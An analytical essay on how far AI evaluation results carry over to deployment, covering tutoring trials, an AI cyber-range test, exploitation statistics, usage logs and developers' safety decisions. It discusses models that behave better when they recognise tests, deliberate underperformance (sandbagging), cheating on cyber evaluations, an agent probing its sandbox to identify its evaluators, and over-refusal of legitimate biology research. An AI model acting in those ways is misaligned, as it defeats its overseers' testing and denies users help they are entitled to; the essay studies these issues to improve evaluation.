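In Sierra Leone, pupils who were already good at mathematics gained more. The effect grew by 0.195 standard deviations for each standard deviation of prior skill. If that relationship is linear, a pupil one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45 standard deviations, and a pupil one standard deviation below gained about 0.06. A school made up of pupils at that lower level would see only about a quarter of the average effect, even with the same teachers, lessons and software.

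AI help for teachers shows less consistent results. In *Tutor CoPilot* (2024), human tutors received AI suggestions during their sessions. Their pupils were 4 percentage points more likely to master the topic, and the gain was up to 9 points for pupils of the lower-rated tutors. But the Hechinger Report's *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* describes a trial with 193 teachers in Turkey that found no such gain. Average achievement didn't change when teachers got a customised AI assistant, and it fell among pupils of the lower-performing teachers.

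These teachers mostly used the assistant to write notes, assignments and exams. The lead researcher suspects that stronger teachers revised what it produced and weaker ones used it unchanged. If so, less skilled users benefit more from AI when it prevents mistakes as they work, but AI is more dangerous when they have to check its output. The study couldn't test this explanation, because the researchers neither observed lessons nor read the materials. It also identified weaker teachers by their pupils' earlier marks, which may partly reflect the pupils rather than the teachers.

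Expert supervision could reduce the danger. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a British trial with 165 pupils, human tutors checked every message that Google's LearnLM drafted and could rewrite it before sending. Pupils taught this way solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for pupils who had human tutors alone. The trial had no group with unsupervised AI, so it doesn't show how much the checking contributed.

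Teachers can also exert control in advance by designing the tool. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors designed AI tools for problems in their own classes, and learning rose by 0.32 standard deviations at the student level. In Maryland, by contrast, the university supplied the tool. The 19-university trial was too small to compare the instructors' designs with each other, and most of its classes were in applied science and technology.

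*StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigns students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, to AI tutoring, human tutoring or no tutoring. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent learning gains. The study also randomly assigns each student in the AI group to a particular model, and adds new models as they appear. With enough models, researchers could check whether those with higher benchmark scores teach better.

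The table lists the five modifiers and the most direct evidence for each. The task standard is the only one that researchers changed while keeping everything else the same.

| Modifier | Trial or study | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Sierra Leone | effect larger by 0.195 SD for each SD of prior mathematics skill | the direction differs in other trials |
| Take-up | Tennessee | small gains; pupils messaged the tutor in 17% of sessions with a mistake | pupils chose how much to use it |
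| Supervision | LearnLM in British schools | 66.2% success with supervised AI, 60.7% with human tutors alone | no group with unsupervised AI |
| Task standard | METR's merge study | scores 24 points lower with maintainers than with automatic tests | four maintainers, and no chance to revise |
| Time | METR's two developer trials | from 19% slower to 18% faster among returning developers | developers chose whether to return and which tasks to submit |

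## Observations of deployed systems

Trials end after a few weeks or months, and their participants know that someone is studying them. Records of ordinary use can avoid both problems. Developers log what people ask their models to do, and security firms count the software flaws that attackers exploit. These records can include people no trial could recruit, such as criminals. But nobody randomly assigned access to the models, so the records rarely show what would have happened without them. The records also contain only what someone noticed and recorded.

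Cybersecurity allows the most direct comparison between test results and records of real attacks. In tests, AI agents can carry out a whole attack on a simulated network, and real attacks are common enough for researchers to count.

### The Zero Energy test

A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built to imitate a small, weakly defended company. AISI has since built harder ranges, the hardest of which is Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded each time they finished a run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, did not solve the range once.

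Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic, automated protection on each machine and a separate workstation for administrators, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The models began without login details and had to recover the password hash of the research network's main administrator. A password hash is a scrambled form of a password that attackers can often use in its place.

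AISI hadn't planted a route to this goal. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route either, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The models found their own routes by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI, which designed the test, had wrongly expected that no public model would solve the range in 2026.

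GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. If the runs were independent, its true success rate on this range is at least 78%, at the 95% confidence level. But all 12 runs attacked the same network, Zero Energy, so they provide very little evidence about what share of other networks the model could break into.

A single range can also exaggerate how suddenly models improved. On that range, the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra looks like a change from no ability to complete mastery. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the same two models solved 34 and 86 of the 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, which use real systems. The rise from 15% to 38% is large, but GPT-6 Astra still left most of the challenges unsolved.

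### How the range differs from a real target

AISI and the news coverage describe many differences between the range and a real company's network. The table gives the likely direction of the bias from each difference. "Overstates" means that the result makes the models look more dangerous to real organisations than they are. The directions are judgements, since nobody has varied these features one at a time.

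| Feature of the test | Likely bias | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber safeguards switched off | overstates | the public product refuses many such requests |
| No security team, human or AI | overstates | nobody reacted to alerts during runs that lasted hours |
| Some Windows protections for login secrets switched off | overstates | the models were looking for a login secret |
| Security updates from before September 2026 | slightly overstates | a well-run network would have newer ones, though many real networks are late |
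| Access to internal systems through a router error | overstates | an outsider would first have to get in |
| One narrow goal | overstates | an attacker still has to steal data or do damage afterwards |
| Small network | unclear | there is less to search, but there are also fewer mistakes to find |
| No cloud services | unclear | most organisations use them, and attacking them takes different skills |
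| No real users | understates | there was nobody to trick into revealing a password |
| No old or neglected systems | understates | these are often the easiest way in |
| No internet connection | understates | the models couldn't look anything up or download tools |
| Limited budget and no human helper | understates | more money, better software or an expert could raise the success rate |

The router error let the models reach internal services from the start, although they still had no passwords. AISI, quoted by Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, calls this a position of assumed compromise. The test is therefore a poor guide to attacks from outside but a fairly good one to what happens after an employee opens a malicious attachment. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version, which would show how much the error mattered.

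The lack of a security team probably matters most. A median run of 15 hours would give an attentive team plenty of time to disconnect a machine, but the range can't show whether the models would have worked more quietly or faster against one. AISI's earlier range had the same gap. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes the institute as saying that models were not penalised there for setting off alerts.

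The size of these biases depends on the target, so they don't generally cancel out. A bank with a night shift of security analysts differs from Zero Energy mainly in ways that make an attack harder, while a small manufacturer with an unpatched server and nobody watching it differs mainly in ways that make one easier. AISI describes the result as a minimum because the models may be able to do more than they showed. The result is a minimum for the models' ability, but not for their success against real organisations.

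Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, similarly said that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or can evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

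Even a low success rate could justify the cost of an attack. Suppose a model succeeds against only 1% of real networks, and each attempt costs $168 whether or not it works. Attacking 1,000 networks would cost $168,000 and compromise ten of them, or $16,800 per compromised network. We can't determine from results on the range whether the real success rate is close to 1%.

### Recorded vulnerabilities

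If models were making attackers much more effective, the effect might appear in the records of software flaws. Security researchers register publicly known flaws in a shared catalogue, each under a CVE number. The catalogue gained more than 100,000 entries in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026).

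The security firm VulnCheck tracks which of these flaws attackers use. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 495 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the flaws published in that period. The ratio was 1.9% a year earlier, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, and Clubic reports that it has stayed near 1.4% since.

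The number of attacks can grow even when the share of flaws exploited falls or stays steady. If 1.4% holds for 100,000 flaws, attackers exploited about 1,400 of them. If 1.9% held throughout 2025, when there were fewer than 50,000 flaws, they exploited at most 950. The number would then have risen by about half while the share fell by a quarter. The 1.4% is also a ratio between two different groups, because some of the flaws that attackers began exploiting in 2026 dated from earlier years.

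Attackers exploited flaws that researchers had found with the help of AI no more often than other flaws. Of 1,061 such AI-assisted finds, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. With so few cases, the long-run rate could be between about 0.7% and 2.2%, and attackers had had little time to exploit the newest flaws. Garrity notes that Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws with AI, but that only 126 had published CVE entries and attackers had exploited one.

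Garrity's conclusion that people have overhyped AI-assisted discovery relative to the evidence seems too strong. Somebody reported each of the 1,061 flaws so that the software's makers could fix it. An attacker who finds a flaw with a model has a strong reason to keep it secret, and the flaw enters the catalogue only if a defender catches the attack. These data measure what happened to defenders' discoveries and can't show how many flaws attackers found with AI.

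Another figure from the same study suggests that attacks became faster. Among flaws that became known to be exploited, the median time between publication and evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But the number exploited within 31 days of publication hardly changed, at roughly 200 compared with 194 in the first half of 2025.

### Reports of actual misuse

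Developers can sometimes observe an attack directly because the attacker is using their model. Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it assessed to be sponsored by the Chinese state, had targeted roughly 30 organisations. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* describes this as the first publicly known state-backed campaign in which a leading model ran most of the intrusion.

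A developer's report of misuse proves that someone can use a released model this way, which a test on a cyber range cannot prove. It doesn't show how common the misuse is. If a developer discovers 10 misuse campaigns one year and 20 the next, the number of campaigns may have doubled, or there may have been 100 in both years and the share detected rose from 10% to 20%. The report also doesn't show uplift, since a state's hackers can do a great deal without a model.

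Victims and governments often can't establish which tools an attacker used, so their reports have a different weakness. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. In November, an attack disrupted online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, and the prime minister said AI tools appeared to have enabled it. The government had not named the tools or finished its investigation.

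According to the NCSC, the recent attacks used known weaknesses and gave attackers no abilities that ordinary criminals lacked, but they were faster, cheaper and more persistent. Zero Energy's models, by contrast, had to devise new techniques. Attackers choose their targets, and someone who can get into a poorly maintained network with a familiar method has no reason to spend 15 hours on a hardened one. Real attacks are therefore mostly evidence of what works against easy targets, and their reliance on known weaknesses doesn't mean that the range overstated what the models can do.

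### Why the records don't settle the question

The vulnerability data for the first half of 2026 can't count as evidence that GPT-6 Astra's range result is a poor guide to real networks, because the model came out in September. The records since then are more relevant, but the number of recorded attacks depends on several things besides a model's ability.

If a company uses a capable model to find and fix a flaw before anyone attacks it, the number of recorded flaws rises and the share that attackers exploit falls. A more capable model could therefore produce the low share that Garrity takes as reassuring. The share could also rise in the short run, because publishing a flaw alerts attackers to a weakness that remains in every affected company that has not yet installed the fix.

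Successful attacks may also go unseen. VulnCheck runs real but deliberately vulnerable machines to attract attackers, and these machines recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 exploited flaws. Only 12 of those 61 were on the American government's list of exploited flaws. Two careful organisations can therefore disagree widely about which flaws attackers are using, and a flaw that a spy uses to steal documents without disrupting anything may never appear on either list.

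Many attacks don't need a catalogued flaw. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, citing the NCSC's annual review, reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through four routes. Two of these, phishing and the misuse of valid accounts, work even when all software is up to date. A model that writes better phishing messages could therefore cause many more break-ins without changing the vulnerability figures.

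Developers restrict access to the cyber ability that AISI measured. OpenAI says that, in its tests of attempts to get round the cyber safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Someone using the public product might therefore get less help from the more capable model. As a rough illustration, multiplying the share of requests that get through by the share of FrontierCyber challenges each model solved gives about 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol (0.41 × 15%) and about 3% for GPT-6 Astra (0.085 × 38%).

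Retrying reverses the comparison. If an attacker made ten independent attempts, at least one would get through to GPT-5.6 Sol more than 99% of the time and to GPT-6 Astra about 59% of the time. The products would be about 15% and 22%. In practice, repeated attempts are not independent, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, so neither calculation is a forecast. They show that the direction of the change can depend on how persistent the user is.

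This protection may be temporary, because anyone can remove the safeguards from a model with downloadable weights. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's cyber abilities in 2027, based on a lag of four to six months behind the leading models. But AISI warned that the lag it had measured doesn't predict whether open models will reproduce the recent jumps, so the date is uncertain.

### Usage records

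Developers' logs record which kinds of task people bring to a model and how often, which is part of what an evaluator needs to reweight a result for a deployment population. AISI has similarly tried to learn what tasks agents perform by analysing 177,000 of the tools that connect them to other software.

Logs reveal much less about the users. Two users can ask for the same laboratory protocol in the same words, even though one is a student and the other is planning an attack. Logs also usually end before the outcome, so they can show the model's advice on keeping cells alive but not whether the cells survived.

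Which user counts as typical can depend on whether a study samples users or conversations. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's median researcher used coding agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, while researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. The top tenth must therefore have used at least 1.9 times as much as the entire lower half. A random sample of conversations would come mostly from these heavy users, even though most researchers are moderate users.

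The same report estimates how often agents finished the research tasks that staff gave them. In October, agents completed without help 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Staff needed the results of these tasks, so the completion rates are better evidence about OpenAI's research than benchmark scores are.

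Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, 35% of assignments to launch one, and 25% of assignments to write code for the systems that run finished models. A Russian summary, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), also reports 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments in which to train and test models. Someone who applied the overall 46% to a team that mainly writes code for running finished models would expect nearly twice as many successes as the team is likely to get.

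The overall success rate can also change because the mix of tasks changes, even if the agents stay the same. Suppose a team gives its agents only monitoring and serving code, with success rates fixed at 79% and 25% respectively. If monitoring goes from a quarter of the tasks to three-quarters, the overall success rate rises from 38.5% to 65.5%. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges part of its reported improvement may be due to researchers changing which tasks they delegate.

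The bias could exaggerate or hide improvement in the model. Researchers who have learned what agents do well may stop giving them hopeless tasks, which would raise the success rate even if the model hadn't changed. Or they may become more ambitious and assign harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. Separating these effects from changes in the model would require giving the March and October models the same set of tasks. METR's second trial with programmers had a related problem, but in that trial the developers held back the tasks on which they most wanted to use AI.

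The 46% is a success rate for delegated tasks, not a measure of uplift, because OpenAI doesn't say how much sooner agents got the work done. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that apparently finished assignments can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to fix. OpenAI's researchers also have internal models and very large budgets, so a university laboratory with the same tasks but $20 a day to spend might do much worse.

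In a hypothetical choice, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the newest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024. This is good evidence that they find the model valuable, but weaker evidence that it speeds up their work, because the programmers in METR's first trial believed AI had helped them when it had slowed them down.

### Models that recognise tests

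The differences between test and deployment described so far come from the users, the tasks and the surroundings. A difference can also come from the model, if it detects that it is being tested and changes its behaviour. The test results could then be wrong about deployment even if the questions are realistic and the users are representative.

Models have become good at working out what environment they are running in. In April 2026, AISI reported that it had placed an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to reveal little about the outside. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's research history.

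Developers now check before release for signs that a model recognises it is being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes the model's tests, reports more of these signs than in earlier models, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Such signs don't prove that the model would have acted differently if it hadn't recognised the test.

If a model does behave better when it recognises a test, however, the error can be large. Suppose it ignores users' restrictions in 5% of real tasks but never in tests it recognises, and it recognises 80% of them. Evaluators will see violations in only 1% of tests. If the next model recognises 90%, they will see violations in 0.5% and may conclude that it ignores restrictions half as often, even though the rate in real tasks is still 5%.

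This is a problem of conduct (what the model chooses to do) rather than ability (what it can do when it tries). A model that recovered the administrator's password hash in Zero Energy was able to do so, whether or not it recognised that it was being tested. But it might have refused to attack a network it believed was real, in which case the test would still be right about its ability but would mislead anyone who used it to predict the model's conduct.

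A failure is harder to interpret. Apart from a lack of ability or poor elicitation, the cause may be that the model recognised the test and deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. Test recognition is therefore a greater threat to reassuring results than to alarming ones. (Cheating is the exception, since it inflates scores, and AISI found it in all of its cyber capability evaluations.)

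### Tests built from real traffic

Evaluators can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from tasks people have previously requested. They give these tasks to a new model in a simulated environment and examine what it does. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested it in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI concluded that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope.

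This approach also improves the sample of tasks. Real requests contain the vague instructions and half-finished files that test writers tend to leave out, and each kind of request appears as often as people make it. With 54,000 tasks, evaluators have a good chance of seeing behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 tasks.

But the tasks came from OpenAI's own staff, so although they are a good sample of what the company's engineers do, they poorly represent what a hospital or a criminal would do. Misuse is also rare in ordinary traffic, so evaluators studying it have to search the logs for suspicious cases, and they will find the kinds they already know how to look for.

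Old conversations also fit a new model imperfectly, because the user's second message was a reply to the previous model's answer and may make no sense after a different one. Evaluators can have another model write the user's replies, but in the Oxford medical trial simulated patients did much better than real ones. To test an agent, evaluators must also simulate the files, websites and programs it would have used. A capable model may again detect that it is being tested if a simulated website never changes.

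Observing a model after release removes the need to simulate deployment, and it can reveal behaviour that no evaluator thought to test for. However, any harm observed this way is real. Observation also can't measure abilities that nobody has tried to use, so a first month without incidents is weak evidence about what a determined attacker could do with the model.

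## How safety decisions use test results

Developers have to choose a model's safeguards before seeing how the public uses it, so they rely heavily on tests. A developer can argue from a failed test that the model can't give anyone serious help, or from a passed test that harm will follow. These two arguments require very different degrees of external validity.

### What failing and passing can show

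The argument from failure requires little knowledge of users. If a test is easier than the real task, any model that could seriously help with the task would also pass the test. So a model that fails, even after evaluators have tried hard to get its best performance, can't seriously help a novice or an expert with that task.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, gives a hypothetical example. A developer states before testing that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill at laboratory troubleshooting. Novices with a science background score 60%, and the multiple-choice questions are much easier than helping in a real laboratory. A score of 60% or more would be only minor evidence that the model has the skill, and the developer would need to test further.

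A failed test can be much stronger evidence than a pass, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a new model could give serious help. Suppose also that models that could do so pass the test 98% of the time, while models that couldn't pass 60% of the time. A failure lowers the chance to about 2%, while a pass raises it only to about 41%. But if poor elicitation means that capable models pass just 70% of the time, a failure lowers the chance only to about 24%.

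The argument from failure also assumes that people can't make up for what the model lacks. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) suggest checking this by dividing the performance of people using a model by that of people alone or the model alone, whichever is better. In the desk-based trial by Zhang and colleagues, this ratio was about 0.6 on the virology test but 1.3 on the few questions from Humanity's Last Exam. A model that narrowly fails a test might still help someone who can supply what the model lacks.

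Inferring harm from a model's passing score requires every step between the score and the harm to hold. In Active Site's trial, novices with high-scoring models were no more likely to finish the core tasks than novices without them.

### From "it can't help" to "we can't rule it out"

Companies could once point to biology tests on which their models did worse than experts. Righetti explains in a post for METR that models now beat experts on most of these tests, so the tests can no longer rule out a risk by themselves. This is true even of open models, which anyone can download. In *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection compared its Beam model with 12 other open models on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. All 13 scored between 48% and 61%, well above the expert reference of 31%.

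Making the tests harder doesn't restore the argument, because failing a harder test is weaker evidence that a model can't give serious help.

Anthropic faced this problem in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Under the company's policy, a model needs stronger protections if it reaches a capability threshold, or if Anthropic hasn't determined that it is far enough below one. Anthropic had determined that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below. It hadn't yet determined this for Opus 4, so it applied the stronger protections as a precaution. Anthropic later said that, because scores had risen, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons.

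This decision needed hardly any external validity, because Anthropic claimed only that it didn't have enough evidence of safety. Its existing trials with people couldn't have provided a clear dividing line anyway. A review by Vaccaro and colleagues includes two of the company's trials in which people wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons. People with Sonnet 3.7 scored 2.1 times as high as people without a model in one trial and 1.5 times as high in the other. Only the larger difference was statistically significant.

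The precaution was also fairly narrow, since the new classifiers were meant to block extended help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, rather than single facts that are easy to find elsewhere. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) adds that the company began preparing them before it had a model that needed them.

Once a company can't argue that its model is too weak to be dangerous, its case for safety depends on its safeguards working. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic retroactively raised its risk rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low", after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers. Such a gap would have mattered much less when models were too weak to help with these weapons.

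Reflection's Open Safety Framework instead rates a model's risk as "Limited" if the model doesn't materially expand the threat compared with similar open models. An evaluator then needs to know only whether the new model helps attackers more than existing ones do. If a test exaggerates every model's usefulness equally, the comparison can still be fair.

But each release becomes part of the baseline against which the next is judged. If every new model raised attackers' chance of success by 5% relative to the one before, each increase might look immaterial. After ten releases, the chance would be 63% higher than it was before the first.

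| Argument | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The model fails, so it can't give serious help | a test easier than the real task, and elicitation as good as any user will achieve |
| The model passes, so harm will follow | success at every later step, for the people who will use the model |
| The model passes, so we can't rule out serious help | a judgement that the precaution is worth its cost |
| The model adds little to what is already available | a comparison that holds for real attackers, and a baseline that is itself acceptable |

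### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

Limited capability is still an important argument for safety in areas where models fall short. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the danger that a misaligned model, one with harmful aims of its own, could cause a catastrophe. It first argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do damage without anyone noticing.

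In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. The review was relatively light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but redacted nothing.

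Giving capability the most weight makes sense because evidence of inability carries over to deployment better than evidence of good conduct, since a model may behave well only when it recognises a test. But evidence of inability stops being reassuring as models improve. Anthropic acknowledges that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes and that capabilities may change suddenly as models grow.

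This may already be happening with AI that automates research. In a May review, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from this was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, accepts that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. ai.rud.is notes that models had reached the top of the scale on Anthropic's best task-based tests in this area. Such tests can't show how far a model is below a threshold.

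### Whether to act on scores alone

Some of the people who matter most, such as persistent attackers, will never take part in a trial, which is a good reason to add safeguards on the basis of test scores alone. A persistent attacker may get more from a model than volunteers who are slow to learn how to use it. An early trial may also underestimate a model's eventual effect, because outside developers may build better tools for it in the months after its release.

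Trials are also slow. Four new leading models came out while Active Site's trial was running, and METR's post says companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. A developer that has published a model's weights often can't reverse that decision if a trial later finds a problem. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, so researchers should accept more false alarms than they normally would.

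However, if malicious requests are rare, most of the requests a model refuses can come from people with legitimate questions. *Beam Model Technical Report* says that Beam refused 64.6% of the high-risk requests and responded to 97.2% of the benign ones in BioTIER, a test of whether models refuse the right biology requests. If one biology request in 100,000 were malicious, Beam would, at those rates, refuse more than 4,000 harmless requests for every malicious one. The real number would probably be lower, because the benign requests in BioTIER include questions about sensitive topics.

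BioTIER also undercounts the help that scientists lose when a model refuses their requests. Of the 398 requests that models are supposed to refuse, 149 concern legitimate research that someone could exploit. Beam refused 67.3% of these, and every refusal improved its score. The rules are for general users, so a developer could give verified researchers more access, but a biologist without that access would still lose the help.

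Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that its protections might sometimes affect legitimate queries. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since cited very aggressive biology filtering as one of the company's safety measures. The commentary *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* accepts that the measures Amodei listed had a substantial cost for the company.

A precaution justified by "we can't rule it out" can also last indefinitely. Once models beat experts on every available test, no further score can justify removing the precaution, even if it turns out to be unnecessary. A developer would need evidence about users instead.

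How much evidence a developer needs should therefore depend on what it plans to do. Righetti distinguishes when to start building safeguards from when they must work reliably. A high score seems enough to justify building and testing them, especially as early use gives developers a chance to reduce wrongful refusals. Permanently blocking a whole area of research should require better evidence that the model helps people cause harm. Nobody can tighten the safeguards after an open release, so I think a developer should give more weight to a worrying score when considering one.

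### Regular trials

Righetti proposes running large trials about every six months to check what the benchmarks mean, while companies continue to use benchmarks for each new model. If a trial found more uplift than expected, developers could tighten the safeguards on models they had already released.

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Developers can reuse a benchmark on new models, but it may help rule out danger for only months, until models beat the experts. Righetti therefore considers the annual costs comparable. He thinks the main obstacle is finding people who can run such trials well, and suggests that AI companies could pool their money or that government institutes could do the work.

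Trials large enough to settle the question would cost more. Active Site spent about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial with the roughly 600 people needed to detect a doubling of the odds would cost about $7.5 million, and running two a year would cost $15 million. The true figure should be lower because most of the costs are fixed. Righetti also says that giving participants another model is straightforward, but estimating each model's effect separately would require another group for each one.

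Righetti acknowledges that the plan works only if developers can change their safeguards between trials and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. It would therefore be of little use for open models, because their developers would need the results before release.

### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

Vaccaro and colleagues propose using older trials to predict the uplift from new models. A researcher would fit an equation such as

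U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

U is uplift, the performance of people with a model divided by that of people without one. Each BM is the model's score on a benchmark, and each β is the change in uplift associated with a one-point change in that score. Developers could then estimate a minor new version's uplift from its scores alone, and reserve the trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift crosses a threshold.

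Predicting uplift from benchmark scores is probably the most direct way to connect benchmarks with users, but very little data exists for it. The review by Vaccaro and colleagues lists uplift ratios for three models on one task about reconstructing a virus: 1.32 for Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. Suppose these models had scored 40%, 50% and 60% on a hypothetical benchmark. A straight line fitted to the three points predicts a ratio of about 3.0 for a model that scores 90%. A curve that levels off, as the last two ratios might suggest, predicts about 2.0, and data from three old models can't show which prediction is right.

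Adding more benchmarks makes the problem worse. With three models and two or more benchmarks, an equation with a constant term can usually fit the data perfectly and still predict badly. Scores on different capability tests also tend to rise together, so the data can't show which benchmark should get the most weight. Once models reach the top of a benchmark, their scores stop changing even if they keep getting more useful to people.

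It is also unclear how far a result in one field applies to another. Righetti thinks Active Site's trial is informative about many kinds of threat because benchmark scores correlate across fields. Gupta and colleagues found material uplift only for radiological weapons and concluded that evaluators must test each field separately. Benchmark scores could well correlate across fields even if uplift doesn't, because the obstacles that remain for the user differ from field to field.

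The ratio is unreliable when success is rare. Vaccaro and colleagues treat it as infinite if nobody succeeds without the model and somebody succeeds with it, and would give such a result the highest level of scrutiny. Suppose 1% of people can do a task with or without the model, and a trial puts 100 people in each group. The trial then has a 23% chance of producing an infinite ratio even though the model makes no difference.

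Researchers would also have to measure uplift on harmless tasks and assume that it predicts uplift on dangerous ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking this assumption on pairs of related tasks, but they give two different thresholds. In the main text, their example is a harmless task that explains more than 25% of the variation in results on similar tasks. In the appendix, they accept a correlation of 0.25, which explains only about 6% of the variation.

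### Rules for declaring uplift

The threshold exceedance framework by Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, sets out in advance which results count as dangerous. In the study that applied it, 527 people wrote attack plans, and experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved a model. To count as dangerous, the results had to show a gain of at least a tenth of the scale on one or more measures, after correction for multiple tests, both in plans written from scratch and in revisions of existing plans.

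Requiring both improvements protects against false alarms but makes it easier to miss a real danger. If a study has a 60% chance of detecting a real gain in each comparison, and the two are independent, it has a 36% chance of detecting both. An attacker also needs only one of the two kinds of help. Gupta and colleagues found that the two changed significantly in opposite directions in at least one field.

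Under the framework, the developers responded to the radiological result by training the model against the specific kinds of help they had identified and updating the content filters. When they retested the model, it no longer exceeded the thresholds. This shows that the changes worked on that test, but it is weaker evidence that they would stop attackers who look for a different kind of help.

The outcome measured is still a written plan. By the expert panels' lowest average estimates, the biological plans had a 7% chance of delivering a weapon and the radiological plans 23%. Nobody can ethically carry out the plans to check these figures. A clear decision rule prevents a developer from choosing a convenient threshold after seeing the results, but the estimates remain unverified.

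### Standards for trials and reports

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives 33 guidelines for designing and judging trials. One is to use a threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, instead of the usual 0.05. Others cover steps such as keeping the comparison group away from AI, fixing the model version and planning comparisons between users with different skills.

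The stricter threshold reduces false alarms. To reduce missed dangers instead, Vaccaro and colleagues keep the threshold at 0.05 but ask for at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety. Either choice requires roughly 70% more participants than a standard trial, which has an 80% chance of detecting the effect. For decisions about dangerous capabilities, I would use the extra participants to reduce missed dangers. The stricter threshold seems better suited to claims that AI improves education or productivity.

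The guidelines also set levels for how far outsiders can check a result. At the lowest level, researchers disclose what they did. Higher levels require them to share data and code, have the work independently verified, and see whether the findings hold up when others repeat the analysis or the trial. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves AI trials, and the paper recommends expert review and pilot studies before they are used for policy decisions.

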